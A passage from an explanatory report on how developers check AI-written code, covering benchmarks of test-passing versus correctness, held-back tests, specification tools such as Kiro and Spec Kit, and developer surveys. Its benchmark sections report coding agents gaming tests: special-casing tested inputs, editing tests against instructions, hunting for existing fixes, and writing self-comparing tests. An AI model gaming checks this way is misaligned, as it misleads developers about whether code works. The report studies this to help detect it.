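A forbidden-behaviour test covers only the attack it contains. A function that rejected any email containing the word OR would pass the third test but remain open to other attacks. The developer can give the assistant the general rule, that text from a user must never become part of a command, and keep the particular attack texts for checking the code. Reading the code is still worthwhile, because the developer can quickly see whether it builds the query by joining pieces of text.

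### Passing the visible tests without meeting the requirement

Special-casing means writing code that handles the tested inputs separately instead of following the general rule. The refund function in the first section, which contained only four recorded answers, is an example. Models sometimes do this or find other ways to pass tests without following the rule. To count such cases, researchers need tasks on which a program that follows the rule would fail the tests.

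In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by breaking these instructions. When they changed one expected result per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of a set of short contest problems.

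The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the short problems. In a version with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under one with instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving the model a way to end the task and ask for human help lowered it further, to 9%, but this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

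These rates also matter to developers whose tests contain mistakes. In the refund example, the reviewer who carelessly expected 501 cents on day 31 could find the mistake because the test failed on correct code. If the model sees that test, it may write code that returns 501, in which case the test passes and no failure leads the reviewer to check it again.

#### Rates for newer models

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents in ten kinds of work where honest effort was difficult and a forbidden shortcut was available. The average rate of attempted cheating across all ten ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In the software category, the range was 0% to 68%.

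The software category counted attempts to find the existing fix for a bug, so its figures do not measure how often agents fit code to visible tests. A low rate in one category also does not predict a low rate elsewhere. GPT-6 Sol scored 0% on software but 72% overall. Phan and colleagues also question the design of *ImpossibleBench*, because a model given contradictory tests may repair them and openly report the change, which is different from hiding a shortcut.

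Deliberate evasion seems to be rare in some settings. Three programmers inspected 800 runs of *TDFlow* and found seven that had exploited the tests. The system prevented agents from changing test files and repeatedly reminded them to solve the underlying problem. The programmers were looking for deliberate shortcuts, so they would not have counted an honest but incomplete patch.

#### Visible and held-back tests compared

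Comparing scores on visible and held-back tests catches incomplete programs as well as deliberate shortcuts. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 larger programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents received a specification and visible tests that checked each feature separately. The held-back tests combined features in ways the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping one at a time, and a held-back test would use both in one query.

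Nearly all agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. On the held-back tests, Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. Larger programs also tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

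Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", and some of the agents did game the tests. But combining features is also harder than handling them one by one, so an agent can fail without gaming them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the same distinction and counts a program as gaming only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers. Either way, a developer who relies on the test report will think the program is better than it is.

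*AgentSWE* (2026) found a similar weakness when coding agents had to build other agents. The builders fitted their agents to the visible cases. On unseen cases, even the best averaged 19.1 when creating an agent from scratch and 31.6 when editing an existing one.

### Maintainers' judgments of passing patches

Tests that the model has never seen can also miss problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, which the agents had not seen. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch.

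The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. METR made this adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's pass rate.

Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which tests of behaviour cannot detect, so the rejection rate includes working patches. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable patches.

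Running more tests reveals some of the incorrect patches. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), 7.8% of the passing patches from three tools failed when the researchers ran all of the developers' tests instead of only those in the files that the original fix had changed. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an estimate that incorrect patches that pass the tests inflate SWE-bench scores by 6.2 percentage points. Researchers had seen such patches in automated program repair long before language models.

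A test can also reject a correct program. *SWE-ABS* (2026) treats the developers' tests as a minimum that every correct patch must meet. But OpenAI points out that developers write these tests to check one specific change, so the tests may require details that the problem description never mentioned. This was uncommon in METR's review, where maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

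### Showing tests and holding them back

Showing a model the tests can improve its code but, as the first section explained, makes passing them weaker evidence that the code is correct. In a hypothetical example where correct programs always pass, a model that sees no tests writes a correct program 70% of the time, and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If it sees all the tests, 80% of its programs are correct, but 90% of the wrong ones pass. If it sees only some of the tests, 77% are correct, and 40% of the wrong ones pass the full set.

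| Tests | Correct | Wrong but passes | Wrong and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All held back | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| All shown | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Some shown, some held back | 77% | 9% | 14% |

Showing the model every test produces the most correct programs, but it also doubles the number of wrong programs that get through. Among programs that pass, 82% are correct when the model sees every test, compared with 89% when the developer holds them all back. Showing some tests and holding back the rest also gives 89%, and keeps most of the increase in correct programs. These results depend on how often wrong programs pass the tests that the model has seen, which is 90% here. If that rate were below 45%, showing every test would produce more correct programs and also let fewer wrong ones through.

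In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also lowered performance on the normal tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored performance and prevented some of the cheating. A developer can combine the two by giving the agent some tests as read-only files and keeping the rest outside the project. An agent may still find held-back tests in a neighbouring folder, since some agents in *CheatBench* went looking for existing solutions.

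#### How to split the tests

A random split of the tests catches special-casing, because code that recognises only the visible inputs will fail the held-back tests. It is less useful if all the tests check the same simple things. *SpecBench* suggests showing tests of single features and holding back tests that combine them. In a shop that also offers discounts, the visible tests could check discounts and refunds separately, and a held-back test could check the return of a discounted item on day 31.

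The specification must still contain every rule that the held-back tests check. If it omits whether a refund is based on the full or discounted price, the code may fail a test only because the model assumed the other price. Splitting the tests also does not expose a developer's misunderstanding, because the developer will have written it into the specification and both sets of tests.

#### How feedback uses up held-back tests

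A held-back test loses value when its result influences the next version of the code. If the developer tells the model that a 1999-cent item returned on day 30 produced the wrong refund, the test is no longer hidden, and the model can either fix the rule or handle only that case.

Reporting only that some test failed reveals less, but repeated attempts still weaken the evidence. Suppose a model cannot solve a task, and each of its wrong programs has a 10% chance of passing the held-back tests by luck. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes is

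$$1 - 0.9^k$$

This is 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. A developer who accepts the first program that passes will often accept a wrong one, even though the model was never given the tests and did not generate code to get around them.

Ahmed and colleagues observed something similar with tests that a model had generated from the issue. Of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed these tests on the first attempt, 22% failed the developers' tests or broke existing behaviour. They then let the model revise its failing patches. When they told it only whether the generated test passed, 14 more patches passed, but eight of them (57%) were wrong. For GPT-4o, 11 of 16 revised patches (69%) were wrong, compared with 33% of those that passed on the first attempt. The issues that needed revision were probably harder and some of the generated tests were faulty, so feedback does not account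 for the whole increase in the error rate.

Feedback is still useful for improving the code. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions raised the average success rate from 80% to 83% on normal SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on impossible ones. After using a held-back test for feedback, the developer can move it to the visible set and write another for the next check. For the refund function, the new test could simply check day 30 with a price of 2501 cents. In a large system, where a good held-back test may take hours to write, it makes more sense to save a few for a single run at the end.

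## Surveys and field observation of specification-first and test-first practice

Experiments can fix who writes a specification or test and when, but they don't show what developers do in their own work. According to *Spec-driven development* (2025), a short assessment by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, many developers have adopted specification-driven development. The specification comes before the code in this approach, as in the procedure from the first section. But in the three tools the assessment covers, the model usually drafts the specification and the developer reads it.

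### Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl

In Kiro, Amazon's programming environment, the developer describes a feature and the model writes three files: requirements, a technical design and a list of tasks. *Feature Specs*, in Kiro's documentation, gives a fixed pattern for requirements: "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". A shop might require that "WHEN a customer returns an item on day 30 THE SYSTEM SHALL refund the full price", which translates directly into a test. For a bug fix, the first file describes the current behaviour, the expected behaviour and the behaviour that must not change.

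Spec Kit is a free set of commands and templates that GitHub released in September 2025 for use with many agents. A project starts with a "constitution", a list of principles for every later change. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) explains that the developer then describes what to build and why, and the agent turns this into a detailed specification. The developer adds the preferred technology and constraints, and the agent writes a plan, splits it into tasks and writes the code. The developer is supposed to check each document before the next step. Spec Kit's documentation, in a copy hosted by Mintlify, also requires the user to approve the tests, and the tests to fail, before any code exists.

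A specification in the company Tessl's framework describes a software component, lists its capabilities with linked tests, and explains how other code can use it. A tag indicates which code file the tool should generate. The framework guides the agent to write the specification first, but it can also derive one from existing code.

| Tool | What the developer supplies | Order of work | Who usually drafts the specification |
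|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Description of the feature | Requirements, design, tasks, code | Model |
| Spec Kit | Goal, then technology and constraints | Constitution, specification, plan, tasks, code | Model |
| Tessl | A request, or an existing code file | Specification with linked tests, code | Model |

Böckeler distinguishes three ways of using a specification. In "spec-first" development, it guides one task and then has no further use. In "spec-anchored" development, the team keeps it and updates it whenever the feature changes. In "spec-as-source" development, people edit only the specification, never the code. She tried Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in September 2025 and considered the first two spec-first. GitHub described Spec Kit's specifications as living documents, but the tool created a separate branch for each one, which suggested to her that they lasted only as long as the change.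 Tessl aimed to support spec-anchored and spec-as-source development, and could mark code files with a warning not to edit them.

Keeping a specification could help whoever reviews the next change to the code, because it records what the feature should do before that change. People who edit only the specification are less likely to check the code, even though the same specification does not always produce the same program. Böckeler generated code several times from one Tessl specification and got different results. She reduced the differences by making the specification more precise.

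### Long documents and a false sense of control

Böckeler's main complaint was the amount of reading. She asked Kiro to fix a small bug and received four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. For a medium-sized feature, Spec Kit produced many files that repeated one another and the existing code. She wrote that she would "rather review code than all these markdown files". She thought she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance in the time it took to run Spec Kit and review its output.

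She also doubted that the documents gave her control. Spec Kit's agent researched the existing code and described its classes in notes, which was useful because the new feature depended on them. But the agent later mistook these descriptions for a specification of new classes and generated them all again. In other cases it took instructions too far. Developers therefore still have to check whether the code follows the specification they approved.

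These are one developer's experiences with early versions of the tools. Thoughtworks also found that some tools generate long specifications that are hard to review, but Böckeler works there, so the two findings are not fully independent.

GitHub acknowledged at the launch that "reading walls of text can be tedious". It argues that the extra documents divide the work into small tasks, so the developer reviews focused changes instead of thousands of lines at once. Kiro's makers responded to the problem by requiring fewer approvals. Sharma, in *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, concedes that approving every phase can be "more process than the problem requires". In a faster mode, the developer answers two to four questions on topics such as scope and edge cases, and Kiro then generates all three documents without stopping. The developer can still edit them before the agent writes code, but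 no longer has to approve the requirements separately.

Sharma also describes a tool that looks for ambiguous requirements by having a model interpret each one several times. When the interpretations differ, the tool prompts the developer to choose one. For "remove the record", the developer would decide whether to erase the record permanently or only mark it as deleted. A similar prompt about "last week" could have prevented the emails to the wrong customers in the earlier example. But the tool doesn't prompt the developer if every interpretation contains the same mistake.

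### Approving a specification that the model drafted

Suppose the developer asks for "a full refund within 30 days and half within 60", and the model drafts this requirement:

> WHEN a customer returns an item fewer than 30 days after purchase THE SYSTEM SHALL refund the full price.

The developer wants day 30 to count but approves the sentence because it looks right and is one of sixteen. The agent then writes a test that expects 500 cents on day 30 and code that returns 500 cents. The requirement, the test and the code all agree, and the project's history shows that the requirement came first.

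The developer only accepted a proposal and never recorded what should happen on day 30, so that requirement is not evidence of an independent judgment. The TiCoder participants judged proposed outputs well, but none of the proposals contained a mistake as subtle as "fewer than 30".

Approving a draft before the code exists still has some value. In its case for Spec Kit, Microsoft (2025) argues that code is hard to move away from once someone has written it. A developer who reads only a requirement is not yet committed to an implementation, and may question the words "fewer than 30 days" more readily than `day < 30` in a working program. This advantage shrinks as the document gets longer.

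Some specifications are not independent of the code. When Tessl derives a specification from an existing file, any bug in the file can become a requirement. GitHub recommends Spec Kit for rebuilding old systems whose original purpose nobody remembers, where the old code may be the main source for the new specification. Kiro's "design-first" option can derive requirements from pseudocode, an informal outline of the program. If the outline mistakenly gives full refunds only when the day is below 30, the requirement will probably repeat the error.

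A developer can avoid much of this problem by writing down a few expected results before opening the draft. The note "1001 cents on day 30: refund 1001" would conflict with the requirement above. Kiro's questions about edge cases help in a similar way if the developer answers them in their own words, but choosing between proposed answers is closer to approval.

### Test-driven development inside an agent's loop

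Developers can be even less involved if they tell the agent to write its own tests before its code. *TDD inside the agent loop*, a 2026 article in a series by Thoughtworks staff, distinguishes this from two other arrangements. In one, a person defines the test scenarios and the agent makes them pass. In the other, the agent writes a failing test and a person checks it before the agent continues. In the author's experience, leaving the agent to do everything is by far the most common arrangement.

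The author compared programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote with and without instructions to follow test-driven development. The three tasks, from smallest to largest, were to validate codes for medical appointments, turn raw data into a report, and manage a shop's loyalty points. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the programs and their tests without being told how Sonnet had produced them. The table also gives mutation scores, the percentage of small deliberate changes to the code that made a test fail.

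| Task | Test-driven? | Programs | Tests per program | Mutation score | Tokens per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 2 | 60 | 91% | 0.12 million |
| Small | Yes | 2 | 21 | 93% | 1.02 million |
| Medium | No | 2 | 91 | 87% | 0.74 million |
| Medium | Yes | 6 | 35 | 82% (4 programs) | 2.18 million |
| Larger | No | 2 | 72 | 88% | 0.25 million |
| Larger | Yes | 2 | 22 | 85% | 1.24 million |

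Agents using test-driven development used between 3 and 8.5 times as many tokens as agents working without it, with no clear gain in quality. The difference in price is probably smaller, because the count includes cached text, which costs less. Programs written without test-driven development came first in four of the five ranking rounds, and test-driven programs came last in four. But the three rounds for the medium task used the same two programs written without test-driven development, so the rankings are weaker evidence than five separate comparisons. The evidence is also limited because another model judged the quality and the agents never followed test-driven development perfectly.

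Opus examined the records and suggested why the test-driven programs ranked lower. Without the instruction, the agent planned the whole program before writing anything, but with it, the agent designed the program one test at a time and left out behaviour it had not thought to test.

#### Tests that compared the output with itself

Writing tests first is supposed to prevent tests that merely repeat the code. Some of the test-driven programs had such tests anyway, because the tests ran the program to obtain the "expected" answer and then compared the program's output with it. For the refund function, the simplest version would look like this:

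```python
def test_day_30():
    expected = refund(1001, 30)
    assert refund(1001, 30) == expected
```

Before the refund function exists, this test fails with an error, so the agent can truthfully report that it wrote a failing test first. Once the function exists, the test passes whether the refund is 1001 cents, 500 cents or nothing. Running the test on an empty function would expose the problem, because it would pass there too. The article's general point is that seeing a test fail proves little unless someone checks why it failed.

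In another test-driven program, the agent's code added an employee count to a dollar total, and one of the agent's tests had this sum as its explicit expected value. As the experiments on models suggested, an agent can make the same misreading in the test and the code even if it writes the test first.

A mutation score does not reveal this kind of error. If a test wrongly expects 500 cents on day 30, changing `<` to `<=` makes the test fail, which raises the score even though the change corrected the program.

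The author has stopped telling agents to write tests first and instead uses mutation testing to improve the tests that protect existing behaviour. To gain confidence in new behaviour, the author is trying a tool that displays test scenarios readably and saves the expected results once a person confirms them. If a later change breaks a scenario, a person has to approve it again. This puts a person back into the process, although confirming a displayed result is still a form of approval.

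### What developers say about checking code

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). When asked how they review generated code, 63% said they compared it with the requirements, 56% said they inspected the changed lines, 38% said they relied on automated tests and 21% said they had another developer review it.

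Testing was also where the most developers gave agents a lot of autonomy (53%), and planning was where the fewest did (34%). Developers in this sample seem more willing to let an agent handle the tests than decide what to build. That division is reasonable if the plan contains the expected results, because otherwise the agent has to supply them.

About half of the developers (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a command or accessing the internet, without a close look. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, and the difference was not significant. Reading code carefully does not protect a developer from an action that leaves no trace in the code, such as a command that deletes data.

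Half of all respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. In review, 55% had difficulty with large changes or changes to many files, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Most (69%) agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

Wu and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample. Most respondents lived in the United States, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually interested in agents. Respondents may also have overstated how careful they are. Even an accurate answer of "I compare the code with the requirements" doesn't show who wrote the requirements or whether the developer had worked out any expected results before reading the code.

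#### Security as an afterthought

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then observed 14 of them programming with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants chose from realistic tasks, such as letting users update their profiles, and the instructions did not mention security.

None of the 14 included security in their first request to the model, although they had just discussed it in the interview. (A later passage in the paper puts the number at 12.) Only two found security problems not mentioned in the task. One noticed that the profile code accepted any user ID in the request, so anyone could change another person's profile. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included an attack he had not considered.

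Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers now think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. The evidence for this change comes from the interviews, because they did not observe the same people before AI assistants existed. The sessions show that people may know a rule without writing it down. The developer who found the flaw in the profile code evidently knew that users should edit only their own profiles, but she applied this rule only after reading the code. The other participants may have known it too. A short list of forbidden behaviour would have prompted them to think of it earlier.

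The study setting may have made people less careful. One participant said he was satisfied with the result for the study but would not have been satisfied with it in his actual job.

#### Opinions about code review

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions. A language model labelled the claims in them, and the researchers used the labels to build a theory of how coding agents affect review.

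Many of the writers complained that they could not tell what AI-generated code was meant to do. A reviewer can ask a human author to explain a choice, but often has to infer the intention behind generated code from the code itself. Anchoring could do the most harm then, and a specification written beforehand would give the reviewer something else to compare the code with.

Some writers also said they reviewed polished code less thoroughly, while others said suspicion of AI made them read more closely. Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment partly fits the second claim, since reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated. Agarwal and colleagues present both claims as hypotheses for others to test. Their sources contain opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, and a language model may have written some of the texts.

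### What repositories record

Repositories show what developers did rather than what they say they did. Most of the evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they are merged into a project. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that had traces of a coding agent with 95,759 that did not, all from 391 Java projects.

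Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high with an agent. In a project where 59.4% of human pull requests change tests, that would correspond to about 71% of agent-supported ones. The overall rates were nearly equal, at 60.1% for agent-supported pull requests and 59.4% for the others, but that comparison doesn't account for differences between projects in how much they use agents and how often they change tests.

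Agent-supported pull requests more often added tests (odds ratios of 1.50 to 1.58, depending on the context) but less often modified them (0.70 to 0.76) or deleted them (0.51 to 0.77). Adding a test is easier than deciding whether an old one still describes the right behaviour. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark on which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still passed. If agents behave similarly in real projects, outdated tests could remain after the requirements change.

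New tests in agent-supported pull requests were also more likely to contain an oracle, meaning a check on the result (odds ratio 1.71). A test has an oracle even if the result it expects is wrong. In the 95 projects they could build, the researchers found no difference in how much of the changed production code the tests ran.

#### Why the order of events is missing

A pull request does not record whether the reviewer had an expectation of what the code should do before opening it. Even if the tests were committed before the code, the agent may have written them, or the developer may have seen a draft of the code first. If the tests were committed later, the developer may still have written down the expected results before seeing the code. Milanese and colleagues note that pull requests do not explicitly record how people and agents divided the work.

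Watching people write tests can reveal steps that the finished tests don't record. For *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing*, Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman (2025) watched 12 students test existing Java code with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). One test concerned a function that returns the first letter of each word. ChatGPT proposed "HW" as the expected result for "HelloWorld", and after several revisions the student corrected it by hand to "H", since the text has no space. A repository would contain only the final version, which would look the same whether the student had worked out "H" from the description or copied it from the program's output.

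Repository data can also support opposite conclusions about review. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests had no reviewer except the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% on the equivalent measure for human pull requests. Agent-written code receives more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Neither count shows what the developer expected the code to do. Someone who wrote down the correct refund amounts before asking for the code may judge it more independently than a colleague who starts by reading the agent's summary.

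To measure how common the practice is, researchers would need to record when a developer first wrote down the expected behaviour and when the code first appeared. Recordings like those by Bappy and colleagues could show this, but would miss expectations that developers keep in their heads.

### When developers think the extra work is worthwhile

Even people who promote specification-driven development do not recommend it for everything. Manfred Riem, who leads the Spec Kit project, said that a simpler planning mode may suit one-off work and that Spec Kit matters more when a team needs to trace decisions, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Spec Kit Takes Off as Antidote to Piecemeal 'Vibe Coding'* (2026). The speaker in a talk about Kiro, summarised by AI Engineer, recommended specifications for complex projects and suggested that a direct request may be enough for small changes.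 GitHub considers Spec Kit most powerful for adding features to existing systems, where they have to work with a lot of older code.

Kiro's *Quick Spec* documentation recommends the mode without separate approvals for prototypes and for familiar features where the developer trusts the output. It advises keeping the approvals for unfamiliar work, high-stakes systems and areas with strict legal requirements. Some of the developers interviewed by Bappy and colleagues similarly reviewed code going into production more strictly than code that was experimental or for internal use.

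Lack of time seems to be the main reason for skipping a careful check. It was the reason given in the survey statement about approving code without fully understanding it, and Bappy's participants mentioned pressure from executives to adopt AI quickly. Sharma reports that running tasks in parallel cut the time to build some large features from over an hour to about a quarter of that. A person still needs just as long to read the requirements, so reading becomes a larger part of the total time.

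Most of these recommendations depend on the size or familiarity of a change, but a small and familiar change can still do damage if it is wrong. The fault in the refund function was one missing character in a rule familiar to any shop. Some of the writers studied by Agarwal and colleagues instead favour rules based on risk, which require a person to approve important changes and leave routine ones to automated checks. Under such rules, a developer would write down the expected refund for day 30 before opening the code, but could skip the full set of requirements, design and task files.
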